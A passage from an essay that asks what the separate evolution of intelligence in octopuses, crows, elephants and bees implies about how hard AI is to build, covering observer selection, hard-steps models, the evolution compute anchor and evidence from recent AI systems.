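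If bees and octopuses inherited learning by association from an ancestor they share with us, we can't use them to judge how hard it was to evolve. If their lineage evolved it separately, that is another success outside our ancestral line. Researchers don't yet know which is right. Shulman and Bostrom's reply is therefore much more convincing for abilities like long-distance navigation than for the simplest kinds of learning.

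Engineers have had working methods for learning from association and reward for decades, so simple learning is no longer an obstacle. Several different kinds of artificial neural network also keep improving as engineers make them larger, which suggests that architectures that scale well aren't extremely rare. This evidence comes from engineering, so it doesn't depend on how lucky the worm was. But it doesn't show that the same methods would lead to human-level intelligence.

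The distinction between kinds of luck also changes the earlier calculation with four stages. The evidence from insects, crows and octopuses left two stages, from life to nervous systems and from crows or apes to humans, each with a 12.5% probability of being extremely hard. If four-fifths of the possible bad luck in the first stage involved cells, chemistry or other things that computers make unnecessary, only 2.5 of its 12.5 percentage points would matter to an engineer. The total would then fall from 25% to 15%. The four-fifths is a guess, but any fraction above zero would put most of the remaining risk between crows or apes and humans.

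## Whether the argument extends to crows, apes and humans

If insects and octopuses show that small worms can fairly easily evolve into capable animals, most of the remaining doubt concerns later stages. Other lineages are useful evidence about those stages too, but closer relatives of humans provide less of it. The more recently two lineages separated, the more their last common ancestor could already do, and the success of the second lineage is evidence only about what happened after the split.

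The table uses dates from Shulman and Bostrom for the octopus, crow and elephant lineages.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with us (millions of years ago) | What the ancestor was like | Stage for which the animal is fair evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 | A small worm | From a worm to flexible learning |
| Crow | About 300 | A small, lizard-like animal | From a reptile-like brain to making tools |
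| Elephant | About 100 | A small early mammal | From a simple mammal to something like an ape |
| Chimpanzee | 6 | An ape | Almost none |

### Crows and parrots

A captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom cite this case along with evidence that wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on patterns of tool use, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. In 2016 Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of Betty's species also bend plant stems into tools, so Betty may have been adapting a natural habit, although few animals make tools.

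The common ancestor of crows and humans already had a vertebrate brain, including a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, much of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in layers, while in birds the neurons form clusters. But sensory information passes through a similar circuit in both. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. A second group combines the signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit or evolved it separately.

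Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, reasoned that if both groups had inherited the circuit, it should still develop in a similar way. They injected chick embryos at early, middle and late stages of the pallium's development with a chemical that labels newly formed neurons, and compared the results with those from mice and geckos.

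In one of the two chick brain regions that resemble neocortex, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, while in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in mice combine signals, but the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick's brain don't join the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Marco Grillo, who worked on the study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025).

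This is good evidence for separate origins, but it isn't conclusive, because a structure can survive while the way it develops changes. The gecko evidence is also mixed, since one of their circuits forms in the same order as the mammalian one and another forms like the chick's. Perhaps the common ancestor already had a simple version of the first circuit, and birds later changed it.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) compares catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, are similar in the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere. Exceptions include a region of the bird pallium whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

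Zaremba and colleagues also found that two regions of the chicken pallium start out in different places but develop similar patterns of gene activity. Neurons can therefore come to resemble one another without a shared origin, even within a single brain. This makes it risky to conclude from similar gene activity alone that birds and mammals inherited a circuit from a common ancestor.

*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker et al., 2025) compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type, and also found that inhibitory neurons are very similar in birds and mammals. The title of the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved parts of their sensory circuits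 separately, using many cells that they had both inherited.

All three studies used chickens, not crows or parrots. They help establish what the common ancestor had, but don't explain why crows are cleverer than chickens. The best evidence that crows evolved their cleverness independently is that most birds and reptiles aren't nearly as clever. If the common ancestor had already been as capable as a crow, many of its descendants would have had to lose that ability.

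Crows may also be better evidence than octopuses about brains like ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an animal can behave intelligently by a method that evolution can't extend to the human level. This seems less likely to be true of crows if birds and mammals process information through similar circuits. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest, based on mathematical models, that similar functional demands shaped the circuits in both groups. If so, comparable circuits evolved twice. If birds and mammals inherited the circuit instead, crows still show what can evolve from it, but not how hard the circuit itself was to evolve.

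### Elephants and apes

Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that concludes, from these and other abilities, that elephants are comparable to non-human great apes. Our common ancestor with elephants was a small mammal that probably had a modest neocortex. Elephants are therefore fair evidence that mammals can evolve from that ancestor's level to roughly the level of apes, but they are not evidence about how the neocortex evolved.

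Dolphins and whales are another example, since their lineage separated from ours at about the same time and their early ancestors lived on land. In 2021 Smaers and colleagues compared the brains and bodies of living and fossil mammals and found that the largest-brained groups had reached their present proportions in very different ways. This makes it less likely that they all simply continued a trend that began in their common ancestor.

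Chimpanzees are the animals most similar to us, but they add almost nothing to this evidence because they inherited most of their intelligence from an ancestor we share.

### The extinction of the dinosaurs

One objection is that clever birds and mammals may all have benefited from the same lucky event. An asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago, killing all the dinosaurs except birds. If large dinosaurs had been preventing other animals from evolving greater intelligence, ravens, elephants and humans all exist because of that asteroid.

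The objection relies on older charts of the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for its body. In those charts, the highest values stay flat or fall throughout the age of dinosaurs and start rising immediately after the impact. The impact had to be severe enough to end the dinosaurs' dominance but mild enough for some promising lineages to survive.

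Counting clever lineages may show that intelligence evolves easily after such an impact, but it can't show how rare the impact was, just as it can't show how much luck was involved in the worm-like ancestor.

Newer fossil studies complicate this account. In 2011 Rowe, Macrini and Luo scanned the roughly 190-million-year-old skulls of two close relatives of early mammals and found that relative brain size had grown to mammalian levels in two bursts. Brains were therefore still evolving in important ways while dinosaurs were alive.

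The timing after the impact also differs from the older charts. In 2022 Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. It rose substantially only about 10 million years later, when several groups evolved larger brains. The extinction may have made the later increase possible by giving mammals room to grow and diversify, but it didn't immediately lead to selection for larger brains.

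The evidence from birds fits the objection better. In 2020 Ksepka and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 living birds, fossil birds and dinosaurs. They found that relative brain size changed rapidly soon after the impact, but in many groups this was because bodies had shrunk. Parrots mainly evolved smaller bodies, whereas crows evolved larger bodies and brains, with brain size increasing faster.

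These studies also show why relative brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. A lineage can raise its encephalization quotient by evolving a smaller body, without adding neurons. Birds also pack their neurons tightly. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues found that large parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. Brain volume alone is therefore not enough to judge how capable an extinct animal was.

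Even if the impact was necessary on Earth, other planets might get more than one opportunity. Earth has had five major mass extinctions in about 540 million years, so at that rate we could expect about ten more in the next 1.1 billion years. This reply isn't decisive, because some extinctions might destroy all the promising lineages, leaving no observers on those planets to count the extinctions.

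The objection applies much less to octopuses and insects. There is no obvious reason why large land animals would have prevented octopuses from evolving better brains, though octopus brains don't fossilise well enough for us to see when they improved. So even if we discount crows and elephants, we still have good evidence about how simpler kinds of intelligence evolved.

### No second human-level species

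Humans are the only species known to have reached human-level intelligence. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but they don't count as an independent success because they inherited much of their intelligence from a large-brained ancestor that we share.

Lineweaver doubts that aliens would evolve big brains. He argues that the lineages most similar to ours are on Earth, and none of them has evolved human-like intelligence. He compares estimating when such intelligence would appear elsewhere to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift in English pronunciation to predict when the same shift would happen on another planet.

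The comparison is a useful warning against treating our own history as a universal timetable. But whether a trait looks unique depends on how narrowly we define it. Pronunciation changes in every living language, though no other language has gone through exactly the same changes as English. Likewise, several species other than *Homo sapiens* have evolved good memories and the ability to make tools. Lineweaver's argument is strongest if we define human-level intelligence by what it can do, such as building up scientific knowledge, because even then we know of only one case.

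Isolated land masses provide a rough test of how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Australia, South America and Madagascar each spent tens of millions of years apart from Africa, and none produced a human-level species of its own. If the chance had been 50% in each place, the probability of three failures would be 12.5%. If it had been 1%, the probability would be 97%. Three failures are therefore about 8 times as likely with a 1% chance as with a 50% chance, but only 1.3 times as likely with a 1% chance as with a 10% chance. This is evidence against human-level intelligence being very easy to evolve, but it does little to show whether it is moderately or extremely hard.

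Another explanation for the lack of a second case is pre-emption, Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that the first human-level species prevents any others from evolving. They note that pre-emption might fail if most intelligent species couldn't handle objects well enough to develop technology. But most clever animals outside our lineage can use tools, though whales and dolphins may be exceptions.

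A second human-level species may not have had time to appear. Suppose such species evolve once every 10 million years on average, which would be very fast by evolutionary standards. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so the chance of another appearing in that time would be about 3%. We therefore shouldn't be surprised that we have no equals, whether or not we would have prevented them from evolving.

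Pre-emption by humans can't explain why human-level intelligence didn't evolve earlier in Australia or South America, because people arrived there only recently. Where pre-emption does apply, it only weakens the evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve.

### Whether other animals lacked the right niche

A third possibility is that several lineages evolved brains that could have been enlarged, but only our lineage lived in a way that made a larger brain useful. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel attributed this view to Shulman and the writer Gwern Branwen. On this view, primates and birds both evolved a way of learning that works well in larger brains. But a bird with a much bigger brain would "collapse out of the air", as Patel put it. Our ancestors had hands, which made it useful to learn about tools. They could also cook their food, which partly digested it outside the body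 and left more energy for the brain.

Karpathy added that dolphins have fewer opportunities to use intelligence to change their surroundings, since they can't make fire underwater. Patel also described Gwern's account of why the right conditions might be rare. Evolution can build a skill directly into the brain if it is always useful in the same form, and there is no advantage in learning a skill that is hardly ever useful. Natural selection favours a better general ability to learn only between those extremes, where learning matters a great deal but the right response keeps changing.

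In 2009 Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size, which fits this view. At least in this respect, the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain. The count doesn't rule out an important change in how the neurons are connected.

Flightless birds suggest that to evolve a larger brain, a lineage must benefit from one as well as have a body able to support it. Ostriches no longer need to be light enough to fly, yet they have small brains for their size. They aren't a perfect test, because their ancestors were probably never as clever as crows.

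If the niche explanation is right, there is less need to assume an improbable brain design to explain why humans are unique, but the selection effect remains. Even if very few planets have animals with free hands, suitable food and a sufficiently unpredictable environment, observers will live on those planets. Studying crows can show that a capable brain evolved in another lineage, but not how often such a brain evolves in an animal that would benefit from a much larger one.

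### How many clever species get stuck

In an online discussion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimates, one participant suggested that for every species that reaches human-level intelligence, many others become fairly clever and go no further. The participant thought this would be true even if neurons were ten times smaller and used a tenth of the energy. If the participant is right, brain size and energy can't be the whole explanation, and most clever animals must lack something else.

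Another participant replied that if so many species get stuck, it is surprising that one of the first few succeeded. Suppose three fairly clever species have evolved so far, including our ancestors, and 30 would evolve over Earth's whole history. If each species had an extremely small chance of success, then on the rare planets where one succeeded, it would be equally likely to be any of the 30. The chance of it being the third would be 1 in 30, or about 3%.

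If each species instead had a one in three chance, the probability of two failures followed by a success would be:

(2/3) × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/27, or about 15%

Our early position therefore favours a one-in-three chance over an extremely small chance by a factor of about 4.4. This calculation already allows for observer selection, because it compares only planets where some species succeeded.

The first participant objected that "fairly clever" is hard to define, since the list might include parrots, seals, tigers and some dogs as well as dolphins and elephants. The second participant answered that a broader definition would also raise the number of such species we should expect in the future. If we were the 30th of 300, we would still be in the first tenth. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

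| Our position | Chance of success per species | Factor by which our position favours this over an extremely small chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd of 30 | 1 in 3 | 4.4 |
| 30th of 300 | 1 in 30 | 3.7 |
| 3rd of 6 | 1 in 3 | About 1 |

A broader definition greatly changes what the evidence supports, though it hardly changes how strong the evidence is. If each clever species had a 1 in 30 chance of success, nearly all of them would get stuck, as the first participant suggested. But almost every planet with 300 such species would eventually have at least one that succeeded, so intelligence could be likely to evolve on a planet even if it is unlikely to evolve in any given species.

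In the last row, Earth has much less time left for clever animals to evolve. If only three more such species would have appeared, being third is no longer early, and the evidence disappears. This is a serious weakness, because a billion more years of habitability is only an upper bound.

The second participant also argued from timing. Our last common ancestor with dolphins lived about 100 million years ago, and evolution had perhaps 1,100 million years from then to produce human-level intelligence. If the process was easy and reliably took between 1 and 100 million years, it had a 1 in 100 chance of finishing in any particular million-year period of that range. If it depended on a hard step that could come at almost any time, the chance was roughly 1 in 1,000. Our arrival after 100 million years therefore favours the easy process by a factor of about 10.

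But the limit of 100 million years comes from our own arrival date, which is the evidence the calculation is supposed to assess. If we allow an easy process to take up to 1,100 million years, the chance that it finishes in any particular million-year period falls to 1 in 1,100. The chance is the same for a hard step that could happen at any time, so the factor drops to 1. The argument works only if we have a separate reason to think an easy process would be fast.

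Neither version rules out a hard last step. A short interval, like the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees, is more informative about further hard steps than about the last one.

### Symbolic language

Language is an obvious candidate for what the stuck species lack. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that symbolic language and the genetic code were the two hardest obstacles on the way to a technological society. Both require a code and something that can interpret it. Words have no use if nobody understands them, and the ability to understand words has little benefit if nobody uses them. The code and its interpreters also have to maintain each other. People keep a language going by learning it and passing it on, and the language affects how they think and cooperate.

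Prokopenko and colleagues use a game called the stag hunt to explain why this is difficult. Hunters can catch a hare alone or try to catch a stag together. Suppose a hare is worth 3, a share of a stag is worth 4, and a stag hunter whose partner doesn't cooperate gets nothing. If *x* is the share of the population that cooperates, hunting stags pays better only if:

4 × *x* > 3

More than 75% of the population must therefore cooperate before a newcomer gains by cooperating. Below that level, cooperation tends to disappear, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. A new way of communicating could fail similarly, because its first users have few people to talk to.

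The proposal involves two linked games, one about communication and the other about cooperation. Better communication makes cooperation more rewarding, and successful cooperation makes communication more useful, but failure in either can undermine the other. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to success in both. Many species might come close to language without reaching it, or become so well adapted to a simpler system that they never get further.

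A species that overcomes this obstacle might do so quickly. The hard-steps model's timing tests could then miss the obstacle, as they would miss a step that must succeed quickly or not at all. If language spreads rapidly once enough individuals use it, the period of human evolution could be short even if the chance of success was very low.

A returning honeybee performs a waggle dance to tell other bees the direction and distance of food they can't see. This is impressive, since many animal signals concern only the immediate situation. But bees can't put one message inside another, say that something is absent, or build up knowledge over generations. Prokopenko and colleagues conclude that bees haven't crossed the threshold of symbolic language.

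Prokopenko and colleagues discuss a theory that language began when early humans had to tell others about distant carcasses and recruit help to exploit them. Bees have a similar need to tell others about distant food, and they independently evolved a way to do it. Communication about absent things therefore doesn't seem extremely hard to evolve when it is useful enough. It may have been harder to turn a system for one kind of message into one that can express almost anything.

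Prokopenko and colleagues present their account as a conjecture and don't estimate how many planets would get past the obstacle. They acknowledge that features that seem essential may be accidents of human history. Their account predicts that some animals will have communication systems with a few properties of language. Recent research on birds and whales fits that prediction, but we would also expect to find such animals if language evolved gradually and humans were the first to develop it.

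The milestone argument therefore extends to roughly the level of crows, elephants and apes, but not to humans. Up to that level, we can compare our ancestors with lineages that reached a similar level separately. Other animals have some of the abilities that contribute to human intelligence. For example, crows make tools and bees communicate about distant food. But even if each ability evolves fairly easily, the combination could be extremely rare, and observers would find it in their own lineage however rare it is.

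A second species with a language as flexible as ours would provide the missing comparison. Whales, for example, belong to a lineage that separated from ours about 100 million years ago. If biologists discovered that whales could combine symbols into an unlimited range of messages and pass on accumulated knowledge, that would be strong evidence that evolving such a language from an early mammal is not extremely hard, even if whales never developed technology.

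## What the argument implies for the difficulty of AI

Nobody knows how much luck evolution needed to get from apes to humans. That luck matters to an engineer only if it shows that the problem itself is hard. The argument about AI therefore needs a further premise linking difficulty for evolution to difficulty for engineers.

### From evolution to engineering

Engineers have advantages over evolution because they can plan, copy a design that works and abandon one that doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution is inefficient. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and a great deal of selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also wasn't directed at intelligence, whereas engineers can set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

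But evolution had advantages too. Animals evolved in the real world, so nobody had to simulate an environment for them. Evolution's search may also have been better organised than it looks. Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. He argued that this is too few for evolution to have found good genomes by brute force, so something must have guided the search. Engineers might not have an equivalent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum's count covers only one planet. If life failed on a vast number of others, luck could explain some of the success that Baum credits to a well-organised search.

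In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a similar worry of Jennifer Lin's. Evolution searched among brains with complicated feedback and wiring that changes during life. Lin thinks this range of designs is much larger than the one AI researchers were exploring in 2020, and that nobody knows how to specify it. Even an efficient search by engineers could therefore fail because it covers the wrong designs.

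Even if evolution produced an ability without much luck, it doesn't follow that engineers can reproduce it soon. For example, microbes have been copying themselves from simple raw materials for about four billion years, but building a machine from scratch that does the same has proved very hard.

The extra premise also can't set engineers' ability too high. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone confident enough in AI researchers' ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument is useful only to people who think engineers are roughly as good as evolution at this kind of search, or moderately better.

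### How much computation evolution used

One way to estimate the difficulty of AI without judging engineers' ingenuity is to calculate the computing power needed to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom multiply their high estimate of the world's insect neurons, 10^24, by ten to cover other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution with these 10^25 neurons in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons in real time.

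The cost depends on how detailed the simulated neurons are. An operation here is one step of arithmetic.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 |

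Shulman and Bostrom put the computing power needed to replicate evolution at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but the low end is nearer 10^34 when calculated from their own figures for single neurons. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16. Computers were then taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so reaching even 10^34 would have taken about 120 years at that rate. Avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computation needed, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten.

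Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that the typical animal in our evolutionary past was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is:

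10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

This estimate, the "evolution anchor", is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year-long run at their lowest rate comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations. The two estimates agree only if the neurons are simulated with the most abstract model. With electrically realistic neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about a million times larger.

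Cotra used the anchor as a cautious estimate, and gave only about a 10% probability that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than the anchor. One reason was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. Another was that evolution's populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need.

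Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that this omission could make the anchor too low. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* throughout the simulated period would add about 5 × 10^27 operations, which is negligible next to 10^41. But one game world couldn't hold 10^21 animals. If simulating each animal's body and surroundings took a million operations per second, the total would rise to about 10^43. Simulating every atom would take far more operations, and Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10^60 that they think is still too low.

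Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. They may well be right, since engineers could leave out weather and disease and test reasoning directly. But then the estimate depends on whether engineers choose a good environment, not only on what evolution did.

### Correcting for lucky planets

The more basic problem is that these figures describe one planet where evolution succeeded. If evolution fails on nearly all similar planets, a single rerun would probably fail too, and 10^41 operations would not be an upper bound. Ege Erdil raised this problem in an online discussion in October 2022.

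If only one planet in 10^20 produces human-level intelligence, the obvious correction is to simulate 10^20 planets, which raises the computation required from 10^41 to 10^61 operations. The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) replied that one long search is much more useful than many short ones.

Suppose evolution must complete two hard steps, each of which takes 1,000 times the habitable window on average. Only about one planet in two million completes both in time. Programmers who simulated separate planets would therefore need about two million of them, each for one window. If they kept a single simulation running instead, they would need only about 2,000 windows on average, because evolution could complete the second step later without repeating the first.

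In the hard-steps model, the chance of success rises as the *n*th power of the time available. If the chance per planet is *p*, a single simulation must therefore run longer by a factor of about:

(1 ÷ *p*)^(1/*n*)

For a chance of one in 10^20, this is 10^(20/*n*).

| Hard steps | How many times longer the search must be | Corrected anchor (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
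| 5 | 10,000 | 10^45 |
| 6 | About 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Erdil used ten steps and concluded that selection might add only a factor of 100, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But ten is high compared with the middle estimate of six from Hanson and colleagues, whose model Erdil used and who consider three to twelve steps plausible. With three steps, the factor is about five million.

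The formula also assumes the power law still holds when the search is long enough to succeed. That assumption works fairly well if all the steps are equally hard. With ten equal steps and a chance of one in 10^20, each step takes about 22 windows on average. A search 100 times longer would have only about a 2% chance of success, but even odds would take about 210 windows, so the error is minor.

The error is much larger if one step is far harder than the others. Suppose nine steps take 10 windows each on average. For the overall chance to be one in 10^20, the tenth must take about 28,000 windows, and a search would have to run about 19,000 times longer to have an even chance of success. The factor of 100 is close to the best case, in which all the steps are equally hard. As the example of the locks showed, we can't tell from the dates of the steps whether they are equally hard.

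Starting the simulation with neurons causes another problem, because it skips most of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life and complex cells, which came before neurons. Skipping them removes some of the bad luck but also lowers *n*. If only one hard step remains, running one long simulation is no better than running many short ones. The extra computation then depends entirely on how hard that step is, and might be 22 windows or 22 trillion.

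Extra time doesn't help with a step that succeeds or fails immediately. Programmers could save a copy of the simulated world just before such a step and retry from there, which evolution couldn't do. But a step with a one in 10^20 chance of success would still take about 10^20 attempts.

### The source of one in 10^20

The figure of one in 10^20 comes from Hanson and colleagues' model of expanding, or "loud", alien civilisations. Erdil took from their results that one such civilisation might start in each cube of space a billion light years across, and assumed that each cube contains about 10^20 planets.

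That planet count seems much too high given Hanson and colleagues' figures. They give about 7 × 10^7 galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, with an average of 10^8 stars each. A gigaparsec is about 3.26 billion light years, so Erdil's cube would contain about 2 × 10^14 stars. A total of 10^20 planets would require half a million per star. With one suitable planet per star, the chance would be about one in 2 × 10^14, and the factor for five hard steps would fall from 10,000 to about 700.

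The model also counts only loud civilisations, meaning those that spread through space. If most intelligent species never do, intelligence is more common than the figure implies, and the correction shrinks again.

However, neither point gives a firm limit. The estimate depends on loud aliens being the reason humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If that explanation is wrong, intelligence could be far rarer. Under the Hard Intelligence scenario, where intelligence evolves on one in 10^1000 living planets, ten equally hard steps would multiply the effort required by about 10^100.

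Ahuja and Schmidt put the selection correction at zero to six orders of magnitude, which gives a corrected anchor of 10^41 to 10^47 operations. The lower figure applies if all the important abilities evolved in the last 10 million years, which they consider too short for a hard step. That assumption is unsafe, because under the model we should expect a hard step just before observers appear. The upper figure is reasonable if one accepts Hanson and colleagues' model, but otherwise it isn't an upper bound.

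Observer selection can bias estimates of the computation needed to find a design for intelligence, but not the computation needed to use one. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over the 32 years it may take to reach peak productivity. That figure would be the same even if humans were the only intelligent species in the universe. An engineer who already had a design as good as the one a baby inherits might therefore need only about 10^24 operations to train it. Evolution's luck matters to the extent that engineers still have to search for the design.

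### An insect-level target

Suppose engineers want to evolve only insect-level cognition, starting from a simulated worm like the common ancestor of insects, octopuses and humans. Evolution took about 100 to 220 million years to get from that ancestor to the first insects, depending on when the ancestor lived. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 operations per second for all animals combined, that is 3 × 10^40 to 7 × 10^40 operations.

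This is only slightly less than the 10^41 for human-level intelligence, because Cotra's method counts every nematode-like animal alive at the time, regardless of which lineage the engineers want to reproduce. If abilities like those of a honeybee evolved long after the first insects, even this small difference disappears.

The correction for luck is very different, though. At least two lineages outside our own got from the worm to insect-level cognition or beyond. The earlier count of 30 lineages suggested that about 87% of planets with such a worm would have at least one success, though the evidence couldn't rule out 30%. At 30%, engineers would need to simulate about three planets on average, for a total of at most about 2 × 10^41 operations.

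| Target | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insect level, starting from the worm | 3–7 × 10^40 | Up to about 2 × 10^41 |
| Human level, starting from the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^43 to 10^61 if the chance is one in 10^20, and no firm limit otherwise |

The insect-level figure is thus much closer to a real upper bound. It also avoids one of the main doubts about bees and octopuses, that their brains may use methods that evolution can't extend to human intelligence. That limit doesn't matter if the goal is only insect-level cognition.

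The figure still leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, and it covers only evolution after the worm. Shulman allows that the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. Engineers who started with a network that lacked the crucial feature could run 10^41 operations without success.

If a team matched the insect-level target, it could compare the number of operations it used with the number evolution used. Suppose the team needed 10^25 operations to produce all the target abilities (learning, navigation and flexible control of a body). Evolution used a few times 10^40, so the team would have been more than 10^15 times as efficient. This would be good evidence for the premise that engineers can at least match evolution, because evolution's success at this stage probably didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

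Dividing the human-level anchor by the same 10^15 predicts that human-level AI will take about 10^26 operations, but this requires two more assumptions. Engineers must keep the same advantage at later stages, and evolution must not have needed extraordinary luck to get through those stages. The team's success is some evidence for the first assumption but has no bearing on the second. If evolution reached human intelligence by a one in 10^20 chance, the 10^41 operations it used on Earth would be a poor guide to how hard the rest of the problem is.

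### Evidence from AI systems

Engineers no longer have to rely on such comparisons, because they can measure what AI systems do. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that a computer checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days.

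Machines can do original mathematics. Evolution could provide only indirect evidence of whether this was possible and how much computation it would take. Even a hundred million chips, each performing 10^16 operations per second, would take about three billion years to perform the anchor's 10^41 operations. Learning to do original mathematics therefore requires far less computation than the anchor, whether or not Earth was a lucky planet.

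In Erdil's discussion, one critic said that a theory based on evolution's computation would never have predicted the success of modern AI. Erdil replied that evolution's computation was meant only as an upper bound on what AI would require. The reply is correct, but a bound that is too high by so many orders of magnitude has little practical use once methods that need less computation exist.

The same systems still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and slightly different versions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

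Kelly and colleagues' test shows that AI abilities needn't arrive in the order in which they evolved. Animals had good eyes hundreds of millions of years before any of them could do mathematics, whereas AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems while they still misread some simple pictures. The test doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because it was built from questions that some model had already got wrong.

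The fourth premise of the milestone argument is that most of the difficulty lies in reaching insect-level or fish-level cognition. Progress in AI has weakened this premise, at least as a guide to engineering. Brooks expected reasoning to follow easily from movement and perception, but engineers have since built machines that reason well without first giving them an animal's control of a body.

Tests of AI are now much better evidence than the history of animals on questions such as whether a machine can have a particular ability, what it costs and how reliable it is. Evolution remains better evidence about how often intelligence arises on other planets. The human brain also shows that a single system can combine reasoning, perception, movement and learning over decades, which separate tests of each ability can't establish.

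### What AI shows about evolution

AI might also provide evidence about how hard human intelligence was to evolve. This evidence is unusually good in one respect, because observer selection doesn't guarantee that engineers will succeed. Observers could exist on a planet where nobody ever built AI, just as they could exist on one where bats never evolved sonar.

Progress in AI counts mainly against one part of the Hard Intelligence scenario, the claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and that no smooth path leads to them. After several decades of work, engineers found algorithms that can do research mathematics, and they improved them largely through many small adjustments. That would be surprising if such algorithms were extremely rare.

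But engineers, unlike evolution, could train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, which exists only because human intelligence had already evolved. The usual training method also calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors, whereas mutations are random. Natural selection may therefore be unable to follow a path that this method follows easily.

We also learn little from AI about the other obstacles that might have stopped apes from becoming human. Engineers don't have to find a way of life in which a large brain is useful enough to justify the food it uses, and their systems don't have to invent language in a population where nobody else speaks it.

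The earlier four-stage calculation gives a rough idea of how much AI should change our minds. After the evidence from insects, crows and octopuses, the probability that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve was 25%, with half of that in the stage from crows or apes to humans. Suppose that half of the probability in that stage comes from the possibility that the right algorithms are rare, and that AI's success is ten times as likely if they are not. The total then falls from 25% to about 21%. The inputs are guesses, but the drop would be small even if AI ruled out rare algorithms completely, because most of the remaining probability comes from obstacles that engineers never had to face.
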